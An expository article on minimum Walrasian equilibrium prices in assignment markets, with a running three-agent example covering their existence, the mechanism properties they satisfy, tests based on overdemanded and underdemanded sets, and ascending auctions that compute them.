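# Minimum Walrasian Equilibrium Prices in Assignment Markets and Their Use as a Benchmark for Truthful Mechanisms

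## The market, its equilibrium prices and what is asked of a mechanism

An assignment market is a market for several different objects in which each buyer takes at most one. In the standard example, houses, a buyer may be interested in a dozen but will live in only one, and no two buyers can have the same one. Prices balance the market if, at those prices, every buyer is content with one particular house or with none, and no two buyers choose the same one. Usually many price lists do this, and one of them has the lowest price for every object. If a seller charges these lowest prices, buyers have no reason to hide what the objects are worth to them. These prices also serve as a benchmark for other ways of selling.

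Some sales fit this description because each buyer wants only one object. A household in public housing needs one home, and a second team would have made no sense for the owners who bought teams at auction in the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition. In other sales the seller imposes the limit. Britain allowed each company at most one licence in its auction of third-generation mobile-phone licences, which closed on 27 April 2000 and raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5 per cent of national product (Binmore and Klemperer 2001, *The Biggest Auction Ever*). Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2017), in *Strategy-proof multi-object mechanism design*, cite all three cases and add that the model applies equally well to an imposed limit, as long as the seller asks bidders only about single objects. Modern spectrum auctions, which sell licences in packages, fall outside the model.

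### Agents, objects and payments

The model has one seller, who has *m* objects, and *n* buyers, called agents. There are more agents than objects, so at least one agent gets no object. An agent's bundle consists of the object it gets, if any, and its payment, such as "object *a* for 5" or "nothing for 0". Each agent cares only about its own bundle.

The simplest preferences over bundles are quasilinear. Each object has a fixed worth to the agent in money, and the agent ranks bundles by utility, which is that value minus the payment. Three agents with quasilinear preferences and two objects, *a* and *b*, will serve as an example throughout:

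| | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 4 |

For agent 1, object *a* is worth 4 more than object *b*, and under quasilinear preferences this gap stays at 4 whatever the prices are. That is reasonable when payments are small, but much less so when they are large relative to a bidder's income. Morimoto and Serizawa (2013) observe in *Strategy-proofness and Efficiency with Nonquasi-linear Preferences* that the price in licence auctions often equals or exceeds a bidder's annual revenue. A company that has spent that much may have little left to build the network that makes the licence valuable, or it may have to borrow, and large loans carry higher interest rates than small ones.

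Borrowing can change the gap. Suppose agent 1 has 5 in cash and pays 50 per cent interest on anything beyond that. If *b* costs 1, agent 1 is indifferent between buying it and buying *a* for 5, since either purchase leaves a utility of 5. If both prices rise by 3, *b* at 4 leaves a utility of 2, but *a* at 8 requires borrowing 3 and repaying 4.5, so it costs 9.5 in total and leaves a utility of only 0.5. Agent 1 would now choose *a* over *b* only if *a* cost 7 or less, so the premium agent 1 would pay for *a* has fallen from 4 to 3. This is an income effect, meaning that how much an agent would pay for one object over another depends on how much the agent is already paying.

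With income effects, an agent's value for an object depends on the starting bundle. This value, which Morimoto and Serizawa call the compensating valuation, is the payment for the object that would leave the agent just as well off as the starting bundle does. For agent 1 with the loan, the value of *a* is 5 relative to "*b* for 1" and 7 relative to "*b* for 4".

Much of the theory covers all classical preferences, which are those that meet four mild conditions. An agent always prefers to pay less for the same object. At equal payments, the agent prefers any object to none. A tiny change in payment never reverses a clear ranking. Finally, for any two objects, some sum of money makes up for getting one instead of the other. Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, thought the last condition rather strong. In a labour market, which their model also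 covers, it implies that a worker would take any job for a high enough salary. Quasilinear preferences with positive values are classical, and so are agent 1's preferences with the loan.

### Prices that clear the market

A price list names one price for each object, never below zero, and everybody faces the same list. Going without costs nothing. An agent's demand set at given prices contains whatever the agent likes best at those prices, which may be one object, several objects between which the agent is indifferent, or no object at all. A Walrasian equilibrium, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, is a price list together with an assignment of objects to agents that meets two conditions:

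1. every agent receives something from its own demand set;
2. every unsold object has price zero.

Without the second condition, prices so high that nobody wants to buy would count as an equilibrium, since every agent would be content with nothing. Because there are more agents than objects, the two conditions also guarantee that every object is sold. An unsold object would have a price of zero, so some agent without an object would prefer it to nothing, violating the first condition. For the same reason, every equilibrium price is above zero. Both facts depend on there being more agents than objects. Demange and Gale give an example with two buyers and two objects, where one buyer values the objects at 4 and 1 and the other at 2 and 3. Each buyer prefers a different object, so prices of zero clear the market.

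In the three-agent example, zero prices are not an equilibrium, because agents 1 and 2 would both choose *a*. Under quasilinear preferences, an equilibrium assignment always has the highest total value. Here that assignment gives *a* to agent 1, *b* to agent 2 and nothing to agent 3, for a total of 17, while the next best reaches only 14. The equilibrium prices are those at which every agent is content with this assignment. Agent 1 is content with *a* as long as it costs at most 4 more than *b*. Agent 2, who values *a* only 1 more than *b*, is content with *b* as long as *a* costs at least 1 more. Agent 3 is content with nothing as long as *b* costs at least 4 and *a* at least 3. Neither winner will pay more than the object is worth to them, so *a* can cost at most 10 and *b* at most 7. The equilibrium price of *b* therefore lies between 4 and 7, and the price of *a* is between 1 and 4 higher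 but never over 10.

The price of *b* cannot go below 4. The price of *a* must be at least 1 higher, so it cannot go below 5. The list (5, 4) reaches both lower limits, and (10, 7) reaches both upper limits.

| | At the lowest prices (5, 4) | At the highest prices (10, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | *a* for 5, utility 5 | *a* for 10, utility 0 |
| Agent 2 | *b* for 4, utility 3 | *b* for 7, utility 0 |
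| Agent 3 | nothing, utility 0 | nothing, utility 0 |
| Seller | revenue 9 | revenue 17 |

In both columns, the same agents get the same objects and the gains add up to 17; only the split between the agents and the seller differs. At the intermediate prices (8, 5), agents 1 and 2 keep 2 each and the seller gets 13.

The minimum equilibrium prices are the equilibrium price list that is lowest for every object at once. Demange and Gale proved that with classical preferences there is always such a list, and a highest one too. This needed proof because the lowest equilibrium price for *a* might have occurred only with a higher price for *b*. With a single object, any price between the highest and second-highest values clears the market. The lowest such price is the second-highest value, which is roughly where bidding stops in an ordinary open auction.

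### Where the idea comes from

Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, trace the subject to 1957, when Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann studied how best to assign industrial plants to locations and found rents on the locations that would support the best assignment. In 1960 David Gale formally defined the equilibrium prices and proved that they exist when values are plain sums of money.

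Shapley and Shubik (1971) gave the market its usual form in *The assignment game I*. They studied a market in private homes and showed that equilibrium prices produce exactly those divisions of the gains that no group of buyers and sellers can improve on by trading among themselves. In their example with three sellers and three buyers, the lowest equilibrium prices of the houses are $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, which they called the low-price corner, and the highest are $23,000, $21,000 and $20,000, the high-price corner. At the low-price corner every buyer does as well as any equilibrium allows, even though the buyers are competing with one another.

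Until the 1980s, the lowest equilibrium prices were used to describe a market, and nobody had proposed that a seller should charge them. *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) and independent work by Gabrielle Demange (1982) showed that with quasilinear preferences, a buyer who faces these prices cannot gain by misstating what the objects are worth. Demange and Gale then extended this result to preferences with income effects and to groups of buyers who coordinate their reports, provided the buyers cannot pay one another. They imagined a referee who collects everyone's demands, calculates the lowest equilibrium prices and allocates the objects accordingly.

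### Properties of a mechanism

The referee is following a mechanism, a rule that takes a report of preferences from every agent and returns an assignment of objects and a list of payments. The one Demange and Gale described is the minimum-price mechanism. Papers also call it the MWEP mechanism, for "minimum Walrasian equilibrium price", or the MPW rule. Many other mechanisms are possible, including a lottery for free flats and a separate auction for each object. To narrow them down, Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, require five properties:

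1. Strategy-proofness: no agent can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, just as a bidder for a painting does best to write down its true worth when the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest.
2. Individual rationality: no agent ends up worse off than by staying out, so nobody leaves an auction empty-handed and with a bill.
3. Equal treatment of equals: two agents with identical preferences end up equally well off, like two families with the same wishes applying to the same housing office.
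4. No wastage: some agent receives every object, so no flat stands empty while people are on the waiting list.
5. No subsidy: no agent's payment is negative, as a shop does not pay people to walk in.

Equal treatment allows one family to get a flat and the other nothing, as long as the rent is such that neither would rather be in the other's position. This requirement is weak, but it has legal weight, and bidders in the United States have taken auctioneers to court over rules that discriminated among them. No wastage rules out reserve prices, the minimum prices below which a seller keeps the object. That is a real restriction, since a reserve price can raise revenue, but governments often put unsold licences up for sale again and so do not stick to their reserves. The ban on subsidies keeps out people who would take part only to collect the money.

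The minimum-price mechanism has all five properties. None of them follows from the other four, as Kazumura and colleagues show with mechanisms that each lack exactly one. Charging the highest equilibrium prices fails only strategy-proofness. Adding a fixed entry fee to the lowest prices fails only individual rationality; with a fee of 1, agent 3 in the example would pay 1 and receive no object. Replacing the fee with a fixed payment to every participant fails only the ban on subsidies. A mechanism that never sells anything and never charges anyone wastes every object but has the other four properties. Equal treatment alone fails if agent 1 may pick a favourite object for free before the others compete for what is left. If agent 2's values were also 10 and 6, agent 1 would take *a* for free and have a utility of 10, while agent 2 would buy *b* for 4 and have a utility of 2.

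Pareto efficiency is stricter than no wastage and is not among the five. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome leaves every agent at least as well off, brings the seller at least as much revenue, and is strictly better for someone. The definition includes the seller because otherwise giving the agents money would improve on any outcome. Suppose a mechanism in the example gave *b* to agent 1 for 4 and *a* to agent 2 for 5. No object is wasted, but if agent 1 instead got *a* for 8 and agent 2 got *b* for 4, both would be as well off as before and the seller would earn 12 instead of 9. Such improvements are harder to spot with income effects because the efficient assignment can then depend on how much the agents pay, as Morimoto and Serizawa point out. Detecting an inefficient sale also requires knowing the agents' preferences, whereas anyone can see an unsold object.

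### The benchmark bundle

At the minimum equilibrium prices, each agent has a benchmark bundle, which consists of an object from its demand set, or nothing, and the corresponding price. In the example, the benchmark bundles are *a* for 5, *b* for 4 and nothing for 0. Several assignments may be compatible with these prices, but each agent is indifferent between the bundles it would get in them, so the benchmark always represents a single level of well-being. Any mechanism's outcome can be compared with the benchmark, even if the mechanism never calculates an equilibrium. The comparison uses the agent's own preferences, and the objects may differ. Agent 2 would find *a* for 5 exactly as good as its benchmark, *a* for 4.50 better and *b* for 4.50 worse. The benchmark is useful because Kazumura and colleagues proved, for both quasilinear and classical preferences, that a mechanism with the five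 properties never leaves any agent worse off than with its benchmark bundle. A mechanism that charged agent 1 a price of 6 for *a* in this market would therefore lack at least one of the five.

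## Checking that prices clear the market and are the lowest that do

Anyone who uses the benchmark has to find the minimum equilibrium prices, or at least recognise them when an auction or a computer produces a list of prices. In the three-agent example, a few inequalities were enough. In a larger market, nobody can compare the list with every other equilibrium, because there are usually infinitely many. Checking the list requires only the agents' demand sets at those prices. The check relies on Demange and Gale's proof that one equilibrium has the lowest price for every object at once.

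### Why one price list is lowest for every object

Let *p* and *q* be two equilibrium price lists, each with its own assignment, and let *S* be the set of objects that are cheaper under *q*. Each object in *S* must have a price above zero under *p*, so some agent holds it there. That agent is better off under *q*, where the same object costs less. Therefore, at least as many agents gain from a move from *p* to *q* as there are objects in *S*.

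There are also no more gainers than objects in *S*. An agent who gains has something under *q* that it prefers to its best choice under *p*. This must be an object in *S*, because the agent could have done at least as well under *p* with "nothing", which is free under both lists, or with any object that costs at least as much under *q* as under *p*. No two agents hold the same object, so there are exactly as many gainers as objects in *S*, and the gainers hold those objects in both equilibria, though each agent may hold a different one in each.

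Now take the lower of the two prices for each object, which is the *q* price for objects in *S* and the *p* price for everything else. Give the gainers what they have under *q* and everybody else what they have under *p*. Each gainer likes its bundle at least as much as any other object in *S* at the *q* prices, and likes it better than anything at the *p* prices. Each of the others likes its bundle at least as much as anything at the *p* prices and, since it did not gain from the move to *q*, at least as much as anything at the *q* prices. Any object that remains unsold was unsold under *p* and costs nothing. The new list is therefore an equilibrium. The higher of the two prices for each object also gives an equilibrium, by the same argument with the bundles exchanged. The equilibrium price lists therefore form a lattice. Morimoto and Serizawa (2015) write out the proof for preferences with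 income effects in *Supplement to "Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences"*.

In the three-agent example, the prices (9, 5) and (7, 6) both clear the market. The second list lowers the price of *a* and raises the other price. Agent 1 gets *a* under both lists, and its utility rises from 1 under the first to 3 under the second, while agent 2's falls from 2 to 1. The market also clears at (7, 5), which takes the lower of each item's two prices, and at (9, 6), which takes the higher.

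For quasilinear preferences, *Optimistic-Conservative Bidding in Sequential Auctions* (Hassidim and Mansour, 2018) gives a shorter argument that applies when there is a single best assignment. That assignment is then an equilibrium assignment at both price lists. Suppose that when each object is priced at the lower of its two prices, a buyer who holds one object would rather have another. The other object's price comes from one of the two lists, and in that list the buyer's own object costs at least as much as it does now. The buyer would therefore want to switch at that list's prices too, so the list could not be an equilibrium. This argument does not carry over to preferences with income effects, because the two equilibria may assign the objects differently.

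The proof that a lowest list exists combines equilibrium price lists two at a time, but it also needs the set of these lists to be closed, meaning that any list that equilibrium lists approach is itself an equilibrium. Otherwise, equilibrium prices might get closer and closer to some number without ever reaching it. With classical preferences, the set is closed. There are only finitely many assignments, so one of them must support infinitely many of the approaching lists. Under each of these lists, every agent likes its own bundle at least as much as the alternatives. This remains true in the limit because preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in payments never reverses a strict preference. Any object that this assignment leaves unsold has a price of zero in each of these lists, and so also in the limit. To find the lowest list, we can choose for each object an equilibrium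 in which its price is within a thousandth of the lowest possible, and combine these lists. The result is an equilibrium in which every price is within a thousandth of the lowest possible. Repeating this with ever smaller margins gives equilibrium lists that approach the lowest list, which is therefore an equilibrium too.

Without continuity, a market may have no lowest equilibrium prices, or no equilibrium. van der Laan, Talman and Yang, in *Equilibrium in the Assignment Market under Budget Constraints*, study buyers who cannot spend more than a fixed sum. In one of their examples, buyer 1 values two objects at 8 and 2 and has 1 to spend, and buyer 2 values them at 6 and 3 and has 2 to spend. If the first object costs a little more than 1, buyer 1 cannot afford it and takes the second, while buyer 2 buys the first. If it costs exactly 1, both want it. Any price above 1 and up to 2 clears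 the market, so there is no lowest one. If both buyers have only 1 to spend, no equilibrium exists. In such markets, taking the lower price for each object from two equilibrium price lists still gives an equilibrium, so the only missing property is closedness. Buyers who can borrow, even at a high interest rate, do not cause this problem.

### Counting who wants what

For any set of objects, the test counts the agents whose demand sets lie entirely inside it and the agents whose demand sets include at least one of its objects. The second count includes the first, plus agents who would be just as happy with something outside the set, possibly with nothing. A set is overdemanded if the first count exceeds the number of objects in it. If all its prices are above zero, the set is underdemanded when the second count is less than the number of objects, and weakly underdemanded when the second count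 is at most that number.

Mishra and Talman (2010), in *Characterization of the Walrasian equilibria of the assignment model*, described both the equilibrium prices and the lowest of them through buyers' demand sets, assuming quasilinear preferences. In terms of the counts, their results are these:

1. A price list clears the market exactly when no set is overdemanded and no set is underdemanded.
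2. A price list is the lowest that clears the market exactly when no set is overdemanded and no set is weakly underdemanded.

Market-clearing prices meet the first condition. In an equilibrium, agents who want only objects in a given set each hold a different object from that set, so they cannot outnumber its objects. Every object with a positive price has a holder who wants it, so for any set of such objects, at least as many agents want something in the set as there are objects in it.

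The converse uses a theorem that Philip Hall published in 1935. Suppose that each person in a group has a list of acceptable objects. Everyone can receive a different acceptable object exactly when the members of every subgroup together accept at least as many objects as there are members. If no set is overdemanded, this condition holds for all agents who are not content to receive nothing, so a seller can satisfy every agent. Among the assignments that do this, choose one that sells as many positively priced objects as possible. Suppose a positively priced object were still unsold. Since no set is underdemanded, some agent would want it and could take it, leaving its own object for another agent who wants that one, and so on, until the exchanges reached an agent with nothing or with a zero-priced object. The seller would then have sold one more positively priced object, which contradicts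 the choice of assignment.

Neither half of this argument assumes quasilinear preferences. Malik (2025) uses this in *Walrasian equilibrium* to give a new proof that equilibrium prices exist. Malik defines a function on price lists that raises any price too low for its object to escape overdemand, lowers any price too high for its object to escape underdemand, and leaves other prices unchanged. The equilibrium lists are those the function leaves unchanged. Raising the input prices never lowers the output prices, so by Tarski's fixed-point theorem equilibrium lists exist and form a lattice.

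Half of the condition for the lowest prices also has a short proof that holds with income effects. This half says that a list that passes is the lowest. Suppose a list passes but a lower equilibrium list exists, and let *S* be the objects that are cheaper in the lower list. Since *S* is not weakly underdemanded at the original prices, more agents want something in *S* than there are objects in it. At the lower prices these agents want only objects in *S*, because only those objects have become cheaper. *S* is then overdemanded, so the lower prices do not clear the market, which contradicts the assumption that they are an equilibrium.

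### The test on the three-agent example

The three agents value (*a*, *b*) at (10, 6), (8, 7) and (3, 4). Their demand sets at three price lists are as follows.

| Prices of (*a*, *b*) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | *a* | *a* | *b* or nothing |
| (7, 5) | *a* | *b* | nothing |
| (5, 4) | *a* | *a* or *b* | *b* or nothing |

With two objects, there are three sets to check. In each cell below, the left number is how many agents want only objects in the set, and the right number is how many want at least one of them. A cell passes if the number of objects in the set is at least the left number and less than the right number.

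| Prices of (*a*, *b*) | *a* alone (1 object) | *b* alone (1 object) | *a* and *b* (2 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |
| (7, 5) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| (5, 4) | 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

At (4, 4), agents 1 and 2 both demand only *a*, so *a* is overdemanded and the prices do not clear the market. At (7, 5), no set is overdemanded or underdemanded, so the market clears, but all three sets are weakly underdemanded, so lower prices would also clear it. At (5, 4), no set is overdemanded or weakly underdemanded, so these are the lowest prices that clear the market.

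The highest equilibrium prices have a mirror-image test. No set of objects may be underdemanded, and the agents who want only objects in a set must be fewer than the objects in it. At (10, 7), agent 1 is indifferent between *a* and nothing, and agent 2 is indifferent between *b* and nothing. No agent strictly prefers an object to nothing, so the list passes. The list (7, 5) fails this test too, so its prices could rise or fall and still clear the market.

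In *Overdemand and underdemand in economies with indivisible goods and unit demand*, Mishra and Talman also turned the counts into rules for auctions in which prices rise or fall until the market clears.

### Lowering prices when payments change the ranking

The other half of the condition is that if a set is weakly underdemanded, its prices can be lowered and the market will still clear. With quasilinear preferences, the seller can cut every price in the set by the same small amount. At equilibrium prices, the agents who want something in the set are exactly those who hold its objects, and everyone else strictly prefers something outside it. A small enough cut therefore attracts no one new, and the holders rank the objects in the set as before because equal cuts leave the price differences unchanged.

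For example, let agents 1 and 2 both value (*a*, *b*) at (10, 6), and let agent 3 value them at (3, 1). At prices (8, 4), agents 1 and 2 are each indifferent between the two objects and agent 3 wants neither. The market clears, but the pair is weakly underdemanded. Cutting both prices by 3 gives (5, 1). Agents 1 and 2 are still indifferent between the objects, but agent 3 is now indifferent between *b* and nothing, so the prices cannot fall further and still clear the market.

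Equal price cuts no longer work if agents 1 and 2 each have only 5 in cash and pay 50 per cent interest on anything beyond that. At (7, 4), *a* costs them 8 including interest, and they are indifferent between the objects because either gives them a utility of 2. Cutting both prices by 1 saves them 1.5 on *a* but only 1 on *b*. Both then demand only *a*, so it is overdemanded. The lowest equilibrium prices are again (5, 1), but the seller must cut the price of *a* by 2 and that of *b* by 3 to reach them.

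Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, proved that suitable cuts always exist, so the same condition identifies the lowest prices when there are income effects. They note that Alaei and colleagues proved this independently by another method.

They suppose, for contradiction, that some set is weakly underdemanded at the lowest equilibrium prices, and take a smallest such set. They treat its objects and their holders as a separate small market and add one imaginary agent to represent the outsiders. For each object, this agent offers about as much as the highest outside offer, which is below the current price. They then change one holder's preferences so that it slightly prefers having nothing to having its own object at the current price, but still ranks the objects as before. At the lowest equilibrium prices of the changed small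 market, this holder still gets an object, at less than its current price. These prices also clear the small market under the holder's original preferences, which contradicts the assumption that the original prices were the lowest.

### The chain of indifference

At the lowest prices, a chain of indifferent agents connects every winner to an agent who gets nothing. In the three-agent example at (5, 4), agent 1 holds *a*, agent 2 holds *b* but would be just as happy with *a*, and agent 3 holds nothing but would be just as happy with *b*. The chain runs from agent 1 to agent 2 to agent 3. Neither price can be lower, because agent 3 would prefer *b* to nothing if *b* cost any less, and agent 2 would prefer *a* to *b* if only *a* cost less.

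The same reasoning applies to any market. Suppose a seller lowers the prices of some set of objects. A chain connects the holder of one of these objects to an agent with nothing, so some agent on the chain holds either nothing or an object outside the set, and was indifferent between that and an object in the set. This agent will now accept only an object in the set, as will all the agents who already held one, so there are more of these agents than objects in the set. No set of prices can therefore be lowered, equally or unequally, with the market still clearing.

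Morimoto and Serizawa call this property demand connectedness and derive it from the counting condition. If there are at least as many objects as agents, the chain may instead end at an object priced at zero. The lecture notes *The Assignment Game* (2011) give the converse argument for quasilinear preferences. If no chain from a winner reaches an object priced at zero or an agent without an object, the seller can slightly lower the price of every object the chains do reach.

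Chains also save work. A market with 20 objects has more than a million sets to count, but a checker with an equilibrium assignment in hand can trace the chains directly:

1. Mark every object that an agent without an object wants. If some objects are free, mark those too, along with every object that their holders want.
2. Mark every object that the holder of a marked object wants, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.

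If every object ends up marked, the prices are the lowest. If some objects remain unmarked, only their own holders want them, so they form a weakly underdemanded set. In the example at (5, 4), agent 3 wants *b*, so *b* is marked, and agent 2, who holds *b*, wants *a*, so *a* is marked too. At (7, 5), agent 3 wants neither object, so nothing is marked. *Minimum price equilibrium in the assignment market* (Zhou and Serizawa, 2019) uses this division into connected and unconnected objects to check whether an equilibrium is the lowest and, if not, to find which prices to adjust.

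With income effects, a link in the chain can depend on what an agent is already paying. Morimoto and Serizawa describe a market in which agents 2 and 3 have quasilinear values of (3, 5) and (6, 2) for (*a*, *b*). Agent 1 would pay up to 9 for *a* or 10 for *b* rather than go without, yet prefers *a* at 6 to *b* at 5. Suppose agent 1 finds *a* at 6 as good as *b* at 4. The lowest prices are then (6, 4), with *a* going to agent 1 and *b* to agent 2. Agent 3's willingness to pay up to 6 for *a* sets its price, and agent 1's indifference then sets the price of *b*.

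### Mistakes in checking

In the preceding market, a checker might treat the most each agent would pay for an item, rather than go without, as a fixed value. With values of (9, 10), (3, 5) and (6, 2), the lowest market-clearing prices would be (4, 5). At those prices, however, agents 1 and 3 both demand only *a*, so the market does not clear. Demand sets must be computed from each agent's ranking of the bundles available at the proposed prices.

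Checking one object at a time can miss both overdemanded and weakly underdemanded sets. In the three-agent example at (4.50, 3.50), agent 1 insists on *a*, agent 3 insists on *b*, and agent 2 wants either. Neither object is overdemanded alone, but the pair is, because three agents insist on getting one of two objects. In the market with two identical agents at (8, 4), each object attracts two agents, so neither is weakly underdemanded alone, but the pair is. Hassidim and Mansour say that a buyer supports the price of an object if the buyer does not hold it but is indifferent between buying it and keeping what the buyer has. Both prices have a supporter at (8, 4), since each agent supports the price of the other's object. But the lowest prices also require an order of the objects in which each object has a supporter who holds a later object or none, and no such order exists when the two agents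 support only the prices of each other's objects.

"Nothing" belongs in an agent's demand set when the agent is indifferent between buying and not buying. At prices (5, 4), a checker who leaves it out will count agent 3 among those who demand only objects, find three such agents for two objects, and reject the correct prices. A checker must also apply the requirement that weakly underdemanded objects have positive prices. In Demange and Gale's market with two buyers and two objects, each object attracts one buyer at a price of zero. Without the requirement, both objects would count as weakly underdemanded, even though their prices cannot go any lower.

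A weakly underdemanded set shows that prices are too high only if the market clears. At prices (4, 4) in the three-agent example, *b* is weakly underdemanded because only agent 3 wants it, but 4 is already its lowest equilibrium price. When the price of *a* rises to 5, agent 2 also wants *b*.

The lowest prices always produce exact ties, because the chains are made of ties. A program that compares rounded utilities may miss a tie and wrongly report that prices could fall. If it missed agent 3's tie at (5, 4), it would find only two agents who want *a* or *b*. Exact arithmetic with whole numbers or fractions avoids the problem when values are plain sums of money.

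## Computing the lowest prices when values are plain sums of money

A seller can use the counting test to check whether proposed prices are the lowest equilibrium prices, but still has to find them. With quasilinear preferences, three well-known methods are to raise prices step by step until the market clears, to solve an optimisation problem whose solutions are the equilibrium prices, and to calculate how much each agent's presence reduces the total value the others receive. All three give (5, 4) in the three-agent example, but they require different amounts of calculation and different information from the agents.

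### Raising prices step by step

Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1986), in *Multi-Item Auctions*, described an auction that resembles the open auction of a single painting, except that it sells all the objects at once. The auctioneer sets every price to zero and then repeats three steps:

1. Ask every agent for its demand set at the current prices.
2. If no set of objects is overdemanded, stop and assign each agent something from its demand set.
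3. Otherwise, find a minimal overdemanded set, which is one that contains no smaller overdemanded set, and raise the price of each object in it by one unit.

In the three-agent example, the auction takes five rounds of price rises.

| Prices of (*a*, *b*) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Prices to raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| (1, 0) | *a* | *a* or *b* | *b* | both |
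| (2, 1) | *a* | *a* or *b* | *b* | both |
| (3, 2) | *a* | *a* or *b* | *b* | both |
| (4, 3) | *a* | *a* or *b* | *b* | both |
| (5, 4) | *a* | *a* or *b* | *b* or nothing | none |

At (0, 0), agents 1 and 2 both demand only *a*. The pair is also overdemanded, because three agents demand only *a* or *b*, but it is not minimal, so only the price of *a* rises. Once *a* costs 1, agent 2 is just as happy with *b*. Neither object is now overdemanded alone, but three agents still demand only *a* or *b*, so both prices rise together. At (5, 4), agent 3 is just as happy with nothing, and the auction stops.

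An auctioneer who raises the prices of an overdemanded set that is not minimal can overshoot the lowest equilibrium prices. Suppose three agents value (*a*, *b*) at (5, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 1), so that the lowest equilibrium prices are (4, 1). At prices (0, 0) and again at (1, 1), all three agents want only *a*, so the pair is overdemanded but not minimal. If the auctioneer raises both prices each time, the price of *b* reaches 2, which is more than it is worth to anyone. The auction stops at (4, 2) with *b* unsold at a positive price, so the market has not cleared. If the auctioneer instead raises only the price of *a* at first, prices reach (3, 0), where the third agent wants only *b* and the pair becomes a minimal overdemanded set. Raising both prices by 1 then gives (4, 1).

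### Why the auction stops at the right prices

If every value is a multiple of the price step, raising the prices in minimal overdemanded sets never takes a price past its lowest equilibrium level. The lowest equilibrium prices are then also multiples of the step, so a price below its level is at least one step below it. Suppose no price has passed its level yet and the auctioneer is about to raise the prices in a minimal overdemanded set *X*. Let *Z* be the objects in *X* whose prices are already at their level. If *Z* is empty, the increase takes no price past its level.

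Suppose some objects in *X* are already at their lowest equilibrium prices, and call the set of them *Z*. The agents who want only objects in *X* outnumber the objects in *X*. Those among them who want nothing in *Z* do not outnumber the objects in *X* outside *Z*, because otherwise these objects would form a smaller overdemanded set. The remaining agents, who each want something in *Z*, must therefore outnumber the objects in *Z*. At the lowest equilibrium prices, the objects in *Z* cost the same as before, the rest of *X* costs more, and nothing is cheaper. The remaining agents then want only objects in *Z*, so *Z* is overdemanded at equilibrium prices, which is impossible.

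The auction also cannot stop before every price reaches its lowest equilibrium level. If some objects were still priced below that level, they would together be overdemanded, by the same argument that rules out market-clearing prices below a list that passes the counting test, and the auction would continue.

The proof uses minimality only to show that enough agents want something in *Z*, so other sets can work too. Andersson, Andersson and Talman (2013) identified all of them in *Sets in excess demand in simple ascending auctions with unit-demand bidders*. A set qualifies if, for every group of objects in it, including the whole set, the number of agents who want something in the group and nothing outside the set exceeds the number of objects in the group. An auction that raises prices only on such sets always ends at the lowest equilibrium prices, while one that raises prices on other sets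 can miss them. In the example with values (5, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 1), the pair fails this test at prices (0, 0) because nobody wants *b*.

The choice among permitted sets affects the speed. A minimal overdemanded set can be hard to find, and raising prices on one such set at a time may take many rounds. Murota and Shioura (2026), in *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model*, recommend no single choice but explain the advantages of the largest permitted set, which Mo, Tsai and Lin used in 1988. An auctioneer can find it by tracing who wants what, without checking every subset. The number of rounds then equals the largest increase needed in any single price, and no auction that raises prices by one step per round can be faster. In the three-agent example, that number is 5, and using minimal sets also takes 5 rounds.

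### The size of the price step

If values are not multiples of the step, the auction can fail badly. Zhou and Serizawa (2021), in *Multi-object Auction Design Beyond Quasi-linearity*, give a family of examples with two agents and two objects. In one, agent 1 values (*a*, *b*) at (100.1, 100.5) and agent 2 at (100.2, 100.8). Agent 1 would pay 0.4 more for *b* than for *a*, and agent 2 would pay 0.6 more. The lowest equilibrium prices are (0, 0.4), and agent 2 gets *b*.

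With a step of 1, both agents want *b* at (0, 0), so its price rises to 1. Now both want *a*, so its price rises to 1, and both want *b* again. This repeats until the prices reach (101, 101), where both agents drop out and the auctioneer sells nothing. A step of 0.1 avoids this, since all four values are multiples of 0.1, and the auction stops at (0, 0.4) after four rounds. No step is small enough for every market, because the values may have no common unit.

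Demange and colleagues' other auction does not need one. The agents stand in a queue, and the auctioneer calls on them one at a time. An agent can claim an unclaimed object at its starting price, outbid the current holder of an object by one step, or drop out. Anyone who loses an object goes back into the queue, and the auction ends when the queue is empty. Each final price differs from the lowest equilibrium price by at most the step multiplied by the number of objects or agents, whichever is smaller.

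In the three-agent example, let the step be 1 and let agent 2 choose *b* whenever it is indifferent. Agent 1 claims *a* and agent 2 claims *b*, each for 0. Agent 3 then takes *b* for 1, agent 2 takes *a* for 1, agent 1 takes *a* back for 2, and so on. After ten bids, agent 1 holds *a* and agent 2 holds *b*, each at 4, and agent 3 drops out rather than pay 5 for *b*. The price of *a* is 1 too low, within the limit of 2. With a step of 0.01, neither price could be off by more than 0.02.

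Both auctions require less information than a sealed-bid sale. In the step-by-step auction, agent 1 answers "*a*" in every round and would do so even if *a* were worth 100 to it, so the seller never learns the true value. Lahaie and Lubin (2026), in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, add that auctions in rounds need less communication and often have rules that bidders find easier to follow.

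### Prices as the solution of a linear program

A seller who already knows the values can compute the prices directly. First consider the problem of finding the best assignment. Suppose that objects were divisible, and let *x*(*i*, *j*) be the share of object *j* that goes to agent *i*. The task is to choose the shares that maximise

the sum of *v*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*i*, *j*) over all agents and objects,

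where *v*(*i*, *j*) is agent *i*'s value for object *j*. The shares of each object may add up to at most 1, and so may the shares that each agent receives. No share may be negative. This is a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the limits are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

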